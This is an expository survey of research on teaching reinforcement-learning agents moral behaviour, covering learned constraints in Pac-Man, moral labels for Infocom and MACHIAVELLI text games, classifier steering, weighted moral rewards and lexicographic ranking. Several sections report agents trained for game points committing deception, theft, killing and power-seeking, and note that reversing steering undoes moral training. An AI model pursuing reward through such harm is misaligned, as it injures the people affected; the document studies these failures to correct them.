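| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 0.00284 | 2.7 |
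| Winning | 500 | 500 | 0.05507 | 53 |
| Eating a scared ghost | 200 | −800 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

Before training on the learned weights, the researchers multiplied them all by the same number to make them about as large overall as the game rewards. The last column shows these rescaled weights. The game also takes away a point for every step, which the learned function leaves out. Knoks and Slavkovik list the game rewards in a different order from the learned weights, with losing before eating a ghost, so a reader who matches the two lists item by item will swap the last two weights. They also misprint the weight for winning as 0.5507.

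Noothigattu and colleagues trained a game policy on the ordinary rewards and a constrained policy on the learned weights. The game policy averaged 1,676 points over 100 games, out of a possible 2,170 or so. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 points, out of about 1,370 possible without eating ghosts, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

A third program, the orchestrator, chooses which policy to follow at each step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the highest reward in which circumstances. Its only input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Its reward combined the learned reward, with weight λ (lambda), and the game reward, with weight 1 − λ, and it also took each policy's expected future reward into account. At λ = 0 it should always follow the game policy, and at λ = 1 always the constrained one.

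The agent's behaviour changed abruptly between these extremes. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The values in the table roughly explain why. Eating a ghost earns 200(1 − λ) from the game and loses 930λ under the learned function, and these amounts are equal when λ is about 0.18. The actual threshold is a little higher, probably because the orchestrator also counts later rewards.

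For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator followed the game policy while no ghost was scared. The orchestrator switched to the constrained policy when the player ate a capsule, and switched back once the effect wore off. Anyone watching could tell which policy the agent was following, which is why the researchers combined policies rather than rewards. This shows when the agent is being careful about ghosts, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with eating them.

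### Game goals inside the learned reward

The learned weights support Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that this reward mixes game goals with moral penalties, and the mixing can change which player it ranks higher. Suppose one player loses every game at once, without eating any dots or ghosts. Another eats all 97 dots and wins every game, but eats a ghost in every second game. If eating ghosts is the only wrong in Pac-Man, the first player is morally better. But on the rescaled weights the first averages −225 per game and the second about −148, so the learned function ranks the second player higher because winning makes up for eating ghosts.

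The mixture arises because the demonstrator was trying both to win and to spare the ghosts, and the algorithm fits one reward function to all of the demonstrator's behaviour. Demonstrations by real people would cause the same problem. A woman who hands in a wallet on her way to work is being both honest and punctual, and an algorithm trained on her behaviour might reward both.

The difference between two learned sets of weights doesn't tell us much about the norm, because many different sets can explain the same behaviour. As a check on their method, Noothigattu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on games played purely for points. If we rescale the two sets of weights in the same way and subtract one from the other, the game goals should cancel out and leave only the norm. Eating a ghost does come out strongly negative, at about −1,179, but losing comes out at +612, which would mean that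 losing is morally good.

To set the weights for dots, winning and losing to zero, a designer would have to know already which events matter morally, which is what the agent was supposed to learn from the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses hand-written norms in a version of the same game, and treats ethics and score as two competing objectives. When a more complex norm of "benevolence" replaced the plain ban on eating ghosts, the agent behaved the same way. An objective that measures only compliance is much closer to the separate moral reward that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, but the agent no longer learns the norm from anyone's conduct.

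The mixed reward is useful in practice because an agent trained only to spare ghosts would have no reason to eat dots or stay alive. The orchestrator gives the constrained policy full control whenever a ghost is scared, so that policy has to be able to play the game. The objection is therefore sound against using the learned reward as a moral standard, but not against using it to train this agent. In 2018 the researchers claimed only that their method learned constraints, which could come from laws, business guidelines or moral values. The version published in 2019 had a more ambitious title, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

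Even isolating a constraint perfectly wouldn't reveal which normative domain it belongs to. A cashier who never gives away stock may be obeying the law, following company policy or acting on her conscience. She behaves the same way in all three cases, so an algorithm can't distinguish them from her behaviour alone.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to setting reward values by people's intuitions. They note that research on self-driving cars has penalised collisions by anything from 10 to 1,000. They propose taking rewards from mathematical models that specialists already use. In one of their simulations, a drone carrying emergency aid chooses a route, and its reward depends on published equations that predict a disaster's deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage. They report that rewards based on models worked better and more consistently than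 those they set by hand.

Using the models still requires moral judgement. Rigley and colleagues multiply the three predictions to estimate how badly a place needs aid. If two places have the same number of people affected, but one has half the deaths and twice the damage of the other, they get the same score. Many people would reject that trade-off, but they would have to read the formula closely to notice it.

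### Moral labels for old adventure games

Researchers built the norms into these experiments. To learn how ordinary task rewards relate to morality, we need environments that people wrote for some other purpose. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command and earns points by solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event they found.

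Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. An act counts as bad if anything about it is bad, even if a good reason outweighs this, so stealing a key to free a prisoner would still count as theft. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenes independently, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the seriousness rating 95% of the time. Both followed the same written framework, so their agreement shows that the framework is clear but doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

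On routes that experts had written to reach the full score quickly, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. Players earn points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way but none for helping an old man, and there is no penalty for blowing pepper in a butler's face. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that agents trained on many games like these would pick up bad habits and repeat them in other settings.

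### A conscience trained on moral judgements

Hendrycks and colleagues used their labels only for testing, so the agent needed another source of moral knowledge. They used RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained to classify short everyday scenarios as morally acceptable or wrong. The player was CALM, an existing agent that uses a second language model, GPT-2, to suggest commands and then estimates how many points each will lead to. The researchers turned each suggested command into a sentence beginning with "I" and gave it to the moral model. If its wrongness score was above a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the estimated points, which in effect banned the command.

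This method, policy shaping, changes the agent's choices but not its reward. The researchers compared it with reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each act the model judged wrong. They also tried both methods with their own labels in place of the model's judgements, to see how well a perfect judge would do. Each agent played all 25 games from five starting points.

| Agent | Immorality per game | Percentage of available points | Immorality per 1% of points |
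|---|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Moral model, reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Moral model, policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| True labels, reward shaping | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
| True labels, policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Expert routes | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

Immorality here is the sum of the degrees of all acts that harmed others. Policy shaping with the moral model reduced it by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which seems to come from dividing the difference by the lower immorality score instead of the higher one, since immorality was about 65% higher for the agent without a conscience than for the agent with one. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and the agent earned almost as many points as before.

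The model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and its only input was the command, although "take the coat" may be theft in one scene and harmless in another. Reward shaping can account for an act's consequences, but it worked less well in these tests. With a different model, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, the agent did more wrong overall than with the first (2.44 against 1.90) but less of the most serious kind (0.040 against 0.054).

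Acting morally may still lower an agent's score. These agents were built on small language models that are now dated, and they earned less than 4% of the available points on average. An agent that can hardly solve a puzzle gives up little by refusing to solve it dishonestly. The expert routes earn every point but do far more harm, even though their writers included few unnecessary wrongs. A more capable agent would run into conflicts that these agents seldom reached.

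### MACHIAVELLI and steering after training

Pan and colleagues published a larger collection of labelled games, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as containing 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks an action from a list. The labels measure three kinds of harm. Ethical violations are acts such as deception, theft and killing. Disutility counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off. Power measures the player's influence through physical energy, money, social standing and effects on other people's well-being. Power is the least convincing measure of wrongdoing, since a player can get richer honestly.

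Pan and colleagues trained agents to score points, with and without an artificial conscience that lowered the agent's estimates for harmful actions during training. In November 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues tried steering an agent after its training had finished. They trained a separate classifier to recognise each kind of harm, using games that weren't in the test. On average the classifiers were right 88.8% of the time. When the finished agent played, its probability of taking an action *a* was

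$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

where α (alpha) is the weight on the classifier. Suppose the agent would steal with probability 0.9, and the classifier's preferred probability is 0.1. With α at 0.5, the agent steals half the time. With α at 0.8, it steals 26% of the time. A designer can change α at any point without training the agent again.

The table gives average results for ten of the games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the three harm scores are relative to a player that chooses at random.

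| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained for points with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |
| Chosen by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 66 | 89 |

Training for points more than doubled the score and raised every measure of harm by more than half. Two agents based on Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, scored little better than random choice, so we can't infer from their results how later language models would behave.

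Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering leads to more ethical behaviour than training with a conscience. This is true of the harm scores, and the difference is large for the harm they steer against. With α at 1, an agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent trained with a conscience. But the steered agent lost nearly half its points with α at 0.5, and scored no better than random choice with α at 1. The agent trained with a conscience kept 93% of its points and removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations, which looks like a better compromise. Steering is more attractive when retraining is slow or when different users want different limits.

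The violation and power totals for the steered agents are averages over runs that each targeted one harm, so they don't show the result of steering against every harm at once. This matters because agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. The likely reason is that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to violence.

When the researchers reversed the classifiers' steering on agents trained with a conscience, deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the agents trained only for points. Someone who can adjust an agent's moral weight can therefore also undo its moral training.

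### Conflict and indifference

High scores and moral conduct clearly diverged in these games, but the size of the divergence is harder to judge. Violations add up over a whole playthrough, so an agent may commit more of them just because its game is longer or more eventful. Mujtaba and colleagues also chose the ten games because they covered many kinds of harm, and other games may contain less.

A reward can diverge from morality by conflicting with it or by scoring right and wrong acts the same. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scene of the second kind, in which the agent can help a victim, ignore him, steal from him or destroy evidence, and every choice earns zero. The agent loses no points by helping the victim, so the same policy may be optimal for both reward and morality. The independence claim requires a conflict, where an agent has to do something wrong to get the highest reward.

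Much of the harm in MACHIAVELLI seems to come from indifference, because the agent trained with a conscience avoided most of the extra violations and lost only 7% of its points. The Infocom games give stronger evidence of conflict. In 24 of the 25, the expert route to the full score involved some harm to others. The exception is *Deadline*, one of five games for which Hendrycks and colleagues had to write the rewards themselves. Some of the other games may still have a harmless route to the full score, since the experts were mainly looking for quick routes.

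These figures don't settle the philosophical argument about self-interest, because points don't measure well-being. A game's writers decide what earns points, and a moralising writer could make every theft end in ruin. Plato could accept all of the figures and still say that the thief with the full score has damaged himself. The figures are more useful to a designer, because they show that an agent trained on rewards meant to make a good puzzle or story learned to do more harm than one that chose at random.

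## Adding the two rewards with a weight

A designer with an individual reward and a moral reward can multiply the moral reward by a weight, add the two, and train an agent on the sum. The weight sets how much individual reward the agent will give up for one unit of moral reward. In the wallet example, returning the wallet had an individual reward of −1 and a moral reward of 2, while keeping it had an individual reward of 5 and a moral reward of −4. With a weight of *w*, the total reward is −1 + 2*w* for returning the wallet and 5 − 4*w* for keeping it. The agent keeps the wallet if *w* is below 1 and returns it if *w* is above 1.

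In a longer task, the threshold depends on the rewards that policies earn over the whole task, so the designer can't read it off a table of rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate a weight that makes moral behaviour optimal, and proves that such a weight always exists under certain conditions.

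### From norms and praise to a moral reward

They define a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms plus a function that evaluates actions. Each norm prohibits, permits or requires an action. The evaluation runs from −1, for an act that goes strongly against the value, to 1, for an act that strongly promotes it. The norms and the function must agree, so the evaluation has to be negative for a prohibited act and zero or positive for a required one.

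The evaluation function is there for acts beyond duty, which norms alone can't mark as both good and optional.

The moral reward adds a penalty for breaking norms to a bonus for praiseworthy acts:

$$R_m(s,a) = -(\text{number of norms broken}) + \max(0, E(a))$$

Here $E(a)$ is the evaluation of action $a$. The agent can break a norm by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something required. The formula leaves out negative evaluations, so a bad but permitted action receives 0, the same as a neutral one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further. Leaving out negative evaluations also means that a minor offence and a terrible one receive the same penalty if each breaks one norm.

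In this approach, a policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. An ethical-optimal policy is one with the highest individual value among the ethical policies. The agent's own goal therefore affects only the choice among ethical policies.

This definition makes admirable acts compulsory after all, because an agent must earn the maximum praise to count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, and compare it to game theory's assumption that rational agents always maximise their utility.

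### The Public Civility Game

The example is a small grid on which two agents travel from home to work. Rubbish blocks the agent on the left. That agent can push the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent on the right doesn't learn. It walks straight ahead, but half the time it stands still on the first step.

The learning agent gets an individual reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Its moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent with the rubbish, which a norm prohibits, and 1 for putting the rubbish in the bin. The discount rate γ is 0.7. Three policies are each optimal for some weight.

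| Policy | Behaviour | Individual value | Moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the rubbish aside regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 |
| Regimented | Never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | Always takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

We can reconstruct these values from the rewards. An agent that arrives on its fourth step gets −1 three times and then 20, which comes to −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20(0.343) = 4.67. Arriving on the fifth step is worth 2.27, and on the sixth 0.59. The Regimented policy's 1.43 is the average of the last two. Its moral value is half that of the Ethical policy, so it seems to bin the rubbish in half its runs and push it safely aside in the rest. Binning the rubbish on the fifth step is worth 0.7⁴, or 0.24.

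The Unethical and Regimented policies tie when

$$4.67 - 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w$$

which gives *w* = 3.24/0.62, or about 5.2. The Regimented and Ethical policies tie when

$$1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w$$

which gives *w* = 0.84/0.12 = 7. The table shows each policy's total for a weight in each of the three ranges, with the highest in bold.

| Weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
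| 1 | **4.17** | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1.67 | **2.15** | 2.03 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2.39 | **2.51** |

The upper threshold is the reward the agent loses by arriving one step late. On the fifth step, the agent can arrive and get 20. If it bins the rubbish instead, it gets −1 on that step and 20 on the next, which is worth 14 after discounting. The total is 13, so the agent loses 20 − 13 = 7. Binning the rubbish earns 1 unit of moral reward, so the agent does it only if that unit is worth more than 7.

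With a weight of 6, the agent hits nobody but bins the rubbish only half the time. That might satisfy a designer who thinks binning rubbish is admirable but optional. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted the Ethical policy, so they set the weight at 7.1. They trained the agent for 5,000 episodes with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent settled on the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

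### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

Their algorithm for finding the weight has five steps:

1. Add the moral reward to the environment, so that every policy has an individual value and a moral value.
2. Compute the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights.
3. From the convex hull, take the policy with the highest moral value and the one with the second highest.
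4. Calculate the weight at which these two policies tie.
5. Train the agent on the individual reward plus the moral reward times a slightly higher weight.

They look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to change the original environment as little as possible.

Comparing only two policies is safe because the second step has already removed any policy that is never optimal. Suppose γ were 0.9 and the agent took the same three routes. The values would be about (11.87, −0.5) for the Unethical policy, (8.70, 0.33) for the Regimented one and (7.71, 0.66) for the Ethical one. The Regimented and Ethical policies would tie at a weight of 3, but even at 3.2 the Unethical policy would be best, with a total of 10.3 against 9.8 for each of the others. The Regimented policy wouldn't be optimal for any weight, so it wouldn't be on the convex hull. The algorithm would therefore compare the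 Ethical policy with the Unethical one and find the correct threshold of about 3.6.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where an ethical policy exists, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. The idea of the proof is to compare the ethical-optimal policy with each unethical one. An unethical policy may have a higher individual value, but its moral value is lower. The ethical-optimal policy therefore has the higher total whenever

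$$w > \frac{\text{individual value gained by being unethical}}{\text{moral value lost by being unethical}}$$

In the Public Civility Game, this ratio is 4.08/0.74, or about 5.5, for the Unethical policy and 7 for the Regimented one. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so there is a largest ratio, and any weight above it is enough. The ethical policies all have the same moral value, so the individual reward determines which of them is best, whatever the weight.

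The proof can fail if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose a delivery robot can exceed the speed limit by any amount *x* from 0 to 1, which gains it *x* in individual reward and loses it *x*² in moral reward. With a weight of *w*, its total is *x* − *wx*², which is highest when *x* is 1/(2*w*). With a weight of 10 the robot goes 0.05 over the limit, and with a weight of 1,000 it goes 0.0005 over, but no weight makes it obey the limit. If the moral penalty were instead fixed at 1 for any speeding, any weight above 1 would make the robot obey.

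Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the result as an environment in which behaving ethically is in the agent's best interest. The weighted reward aligns morality with self-interest for the agent, which Sidgwick thought only God could do for people. This leaves open whether an agent trained this way still faces any conflict between the two.

### When no policy is ethical

The theorem requires that an ethical policy exist. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues liken this to the principle that "ought implies can", which says that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But their condition requires a single policy that both breaks no norm and earns the most praise available, which is more than the agent being able to obey the norms.

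Suppose a robot with no money can feed two hungry people, earning 1 in praise for each, but only by stealing the food, which breaks one norm. Doing nothing obeys the norm but earns no praise, while stealing earns 2, so no policy meets both requirements and the theorem doesn't apply. If we ignore discounting, the moral reward is 2 − 1 = 1 for stealing and 0 for doing nothing, so raising the weight only increases the advantage of stealing.

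The designer wrote a norm against theft, but the agent will steal whenever the reward for stealing outweighs the penalty. This is a problem even if, as some people would say, the robot should steal the food. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar write in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper on the same method, that dividing the moral reward into two parts stops an agent from accumulating praise while disregarding norms. The division does help to define an ethical policy, but the agent trains on the sum, so enough praise can offset the penalties for violations.

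The 2022 paper also sets aside genuine moral dilemmas, in which norms contradict each other. It follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a genuine dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This argument doesn't apply to the case of the hungry people, because the robot is subject to only one norm and can obey it. The paper deals with only one moral value at a time, though its authors extended the method to several in 2026.

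### Changing the scale

The weight of 7.1 depends on the units of both rewards. Suppose the designer multiplies all the individual rewards by ten, so that arriving gives 200 and every other step gives −10. The policies rank the same as before by individual reward, but their individual values are now 46.7, 14.3 and 5.9, and the thresholds rise from about 5.2 and 7 to about 52 and 70. With a weight of 7.1, the Unethical policy now has a total of 43.2 and the Ethical policy 7.6, so the agent throws the rubbish aside.

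The two papers show how easily this could happen. In the earlier one, the moral rewards are 10 and −10, so the thresholds are 0.52 and 0.7, and the weight is 0.71. The 2022 paper reduces the rewards to 1 and −1 and correctly calculates a weight of 7.1, but its account of the training gives the weight as 0.71 and the Ethical policy's moral value as 2.4 instead of 0.24. Both figures fit the earlier version of the game. An agent trained on the new rewards with the old weight would learn the Unethical policy, which would total 4.3, compared with 0.8 for the Ethical policy.

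The threshold also depends on the layout of the environment, so keeping the units constant wouldn't be enough. If the trip to the bin delayed the agent by two steps instead of one, the upper threshold would be 11.9. Small risks raise the threshold much further. Suppose a shortcut improves the agent's individual value by 3 and has a 1% chance of hitting someone, so that the expected moral loss is 0.01. The agent will take the shortcut unless the weight is above 300.

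No fixed weight is therefore safe in every environment. For any weight, some environment could offer an individual reward larger than the weight for a wrong that loses 1 unit of moral reward. A cap on individual rewards would not fix this, because when an action only risks a wrong, the expected moral loss can be as small as the risk. The designer has to recalculate the weight for each new environment.

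To calculate the weight, the algorithm needs the probability of every outcome of every action, and it has to find all the policies on the convex hull. If there are *n* of them, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that the algorithm takes roughly *n* log *n* times as much computation as solving the environment for one reward. By the time it has found the weight, it has also found the ethical-optimal policy, so the designer could install that policy without training the agent. People mostly use reinforcement learning when they don't know the environment well enough to calculate the weight this way. They could calculate it in a simulation and train the agent in the real world, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

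Choosing a very large weight in the hope that it is enough can make an agent too sensitive to errors in its moral estimates. The Ethical policy is optimal in theory for every weight above 7, but in practice an agent works with estimated values. With a weight of 600, an error of 0.01 in an estimated moral value changes the total by 6, which is more than the difference of 4.08 between the best and worst individual values in the game. Small mistakes about morality could then outweigh everything the agent has learned about getting to work.

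### Penalties for breaking norms

Emery Neufeld adapts the theorem to an agent that only has to comply with norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from rules) checks whether the norms prohibit an action in the current state. The agent gets a fixed penalty for a prohibited action and 0 for any other, even a praiseworthy one.

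Neufeld counts a policy as ethical if no other policy does better on these penalties. Every finite environment has such a policy, so the requirement that an ethical policy exist, which was a problem in the case of the hungry people, is always met. If every policy involves some violation, the ethical policies are those with the smallest expected penalty. The theorem then guarantees that some weight makes the agent follow the ethical policy that is best for its own goal.

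Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because rescaling the penalty doesn't change how it ranks policies. The paper concludes that the size is irrelevant, and uses −1. This is true for the definition of an ethical policy, but the weighted agent responds to the penalty multiplied by the weight. A penalty of 10 with a weight of 0.7 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 with a weight of 7, so a designer can choose any penalty size but then has to adjust the weight to match.

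Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it on 1,000. The filter in the table is a separate program that blocks prohibited moves during play.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the score alone | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained on score and penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
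| Trained on the score alone, with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on score and penalties, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The penalties reduced violations by about five-sixths but didn't eliminate them. Most of the remaining violations were avoidable, since the same agent ate almost no ghosts and won more games once it had the filter. The theorem describes optimal policies, and training had evidently not found one. A higher weight would probably not have helped, because an agent that put the norms strictly above the score ate exactly as many ghosts. The filter alone worked badly because it stops an agent only at the last moment. Neufeld compares such an agent to a driver who learns that a road is private only on reaching it, and has to turn back.

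In a larger maze with two ghosts, once a capsule has made the ghosts edible, the player can get trapped between them and have to eat one. The filter can't prevent this, but an agent trained on penalties can learn to avoid getting trapped. Training on penalties reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten per game from 0.823 to 0.019, and of orange ghosts from 0.846 to 0.015. The average score fell from 1,546 to 1,228.

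Some different wrongs get the same penalty. Suppose someone ought to keep an appointment and, if they don't, ought to phone to say so. They can go, phone, or do neither. Neufeld explains that in cases with this structure, the theorem prover finds that the norms prohibit both alternatives to going. An agent that misses the appointment therefore gets the same penalty whether or not it phones, so it has no moral incentive to phone.

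### The payoff if everyone did the same

Economists have a weighted sum of their own that doesn't need a separate moral reward. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what her payoff would be if everyone acted as she does. If she plays strategy *x* and the other player plays *y*, her utility is

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

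where π is her own payoff and κ (kappa), a number from 0 to 1, is her degree of morality. With κ at 0 she is purely selfish. With κ at 1 she does whatever would be best for her if the other player did the same, which Alger and Weibull link to Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + 2κ = 4 − 2κ. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth (1 − κ) + 3κ = 1 + 2κ and defecting is worth 2. In both cases, she cooperates if κ is above one half and defects if it is below.

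Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves this threshold at one half, because both terms of the sum are payoffs to the same person in the same units. This is an advantage over adding a separate moral reward. But the threshold does depend on the pattern of the payoffs. Alger and Weibull give an example with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1. When two people with the same κ play this version, they always defect if κ is at most a quarter and always cooperate if it is at least two-thirds. Between those values they choose at random, cooperating two-thirds of the time when κ is one half.

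Alger and Weibull also ask which preferences would survive evolution if people couldn't see one another's preferences. They find that the stable weight κ equals the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type, which is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 for interactions between siblings. The result may help explain why people are partly moral, but it doesn't show how moral a designer should make an agent.

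Estimates of κ from behaviour are low. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* compares GPT-4o, before any further training, with 112 human subjects from an earlier experiment in three kinds of game. It estimates κ at about 0.10 for the people and 0.05 for the model. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemmas, when the other player had moved first and cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time and the people 31%. Another term in the fitted formula, a dislike of getting more than the other player, accounts for most of the model's cooperation. Changing the payoffs hardly affected what GPT-4o did, so it may have had a habit of cooperating. An agent can therefore cooperate often without giving much weight to what would happen if everyone did the same.

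A κ of 0.10 is far too low to produce cooperation in the two-player game, but it can be enough in a large group. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a person with a degree of morality κ evaluates her choice as if each other person would switch to it with probability κ. Suppose each of 101 people can give up a car journey, which lowers their own payoff by 5 but raises everyone's payoff, including their own, by 1. A selfish person would lose 4 overall by giving it up. A person with morality κ also counts an expected gain of 100κ from the other 100 people doing the same, so she gives up the journey if κ is above 0.04.

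The formula leaves out the interests of people outside the game. Suppose two shops sell the same product and care only about profit. The price that would earn each shop the most if both charged it is the price a monopolist would charge. With κ at 1, shops following the formula would therefore both charge that price, and customers would pay as much as they would under a price-fixing agreement.

The version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on *homo moralis* choices behaved differently. In a simulated market with two sellers, it charged less than both the original model and a version trained to be selfish. When the prompt stressed competition, its price was well below what two selfish sellers would settle on. The researchers had trained it on simple games without customers, so it seems to have applied a broader idea of morality than the formula contains. A designer who wanted the formula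 itself to protect customers would have to include their losses in the payoffs.

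## Ranking or constraining the objectives instead of adding them

In the Public Civility Game, a weight of 7.1 was enough to make the agent behave ethically, but it would have failed if the individual reward had been in different units. Designers can avoid this problem by ranking the objectives instead of adding the two rewards. They can also apply the ranking only up to a threshold, or let the agent pursue its own goal as long as its moral return stays above a floor.

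Suppose a delivery robot earns individual reward for delivering parcels and moral reward for helping people it meets in the street. It can follow one of four policies.

| Policy | Individual value | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 10 | 0 |
| Stop only for emergencies | 6 | 5 |
| Stop for anyone who asks | 4 | 10 |
| Look for people to help | 0 | 10.1 |

None of these policies Pareto-dominates another, because each gain in moral value comes with a loss of individual value.

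### A compromise that no weight selects

If we add the values with a weight of *w* on morality, the robot never stops when *w* is below 0.6, stops for anyone who asks when *w* is between 0.6 and 40, and looks for people to help when *w* is above 40. No weight makes it stop only for emergencies. That policy comes closest to having the highest total when *w* is 0.6, where it totals 6 + 3 = 9, but never stopping and stopping for anyone who asks both total 10.

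If we plot the robot's policies on a graph and draw a straight line from "never stop" to "stop for anyone", the point on the line with a moral value of 5 has an individual value of 7. Stopping only for emergencies has the same moral value but an individual value of 6, so it falls short of the line. This policy is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull, and a weighted sum can find only policies on the hull. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) describe a similar case in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, in which a car trades speed against comfort.

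Stopping only for emergencies may be what most people want from a delivery robot, but a designer who tries one weight after another will never see that behavior, because the robot switches from ignoring everyone to stopping for anyone who asks as *w* passes 0.6.

### Putting morality strictly first

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that maximises its first reward and then, without giving up any of that, its second. The delivery robot looks for people to help if morality comes first, but never stops to help if its own goal does. Units no longer matter, because multiplying either column of the table by a positive number changes neither ranking.

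Neither order selects either compromise policy. With morality first, the robot gives up 4 units of individual value for 0.1 of moral value, and it would also give up 4 million. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the assumption that even an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is better than a large gain on the second. It suggests that such an order might suit a critical safety requirement, and compares it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which not harming humans comes first.

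Strict priority is plausible in the case of the man who could kill his cousin for her money, since killing her would be wrong however rich she was. It is much less plausible when the moral stakes are small or uncertain. Every car journey carries some risk of hitting somebody, so a car that puts safety strictly first will never go anywhere if it can stay parked. The passengers' reasons for travelling would matter only if driving were exactly as safe as staying parked.

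### Ranking up to a threshold

A threshold makes the ranking less demanding by treating all moral values above a certain level as equal. With a threshold of *t*, the agent first compares policies by

$$\min(V_M, t)$$

where $V_M$ is the moral value, and then chooses among those that tie by individual value. With *t* at 5, the last three policies in the table tie, and the robot stops only for emergencies because that has the highest individual value of the three. With *t* at 10, it stops for anyone who asks. Thresholds can therefore select the compromise that no weight could. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopted an approach of this kind as suitable for self-driving cars.

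The threshold can represent the line between duty and acts beyond duty, so the robot no longer has to give up all its individual value for the last 0.1 of moral value. But moral value still has strict priority below the threshold. The robot would reject a policy with an individual value of 1,000 and a moral value of 4.9 in favor of stopping only for emergencies. Above the threshold, the robot ignores moral gains. It would reject a new policy with an individual value of 5.9 and a moral value of 50 because switching would reduce its individual value by 0.1.

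Thresholds also make learning harder. Many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of the best plan from a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the best plan from the state that follows. This works only if the best plan doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the threshold of 5 applies to each day's total. A robot that has earned 5 by noon can ignore everyone for the rest of the day, while one that has earned nothing should stop for the next person, even if both robots are in the same street facing the same person. Deschamps and colleagues describe algorithms that deal with this by letting the agent consider its past rewards.

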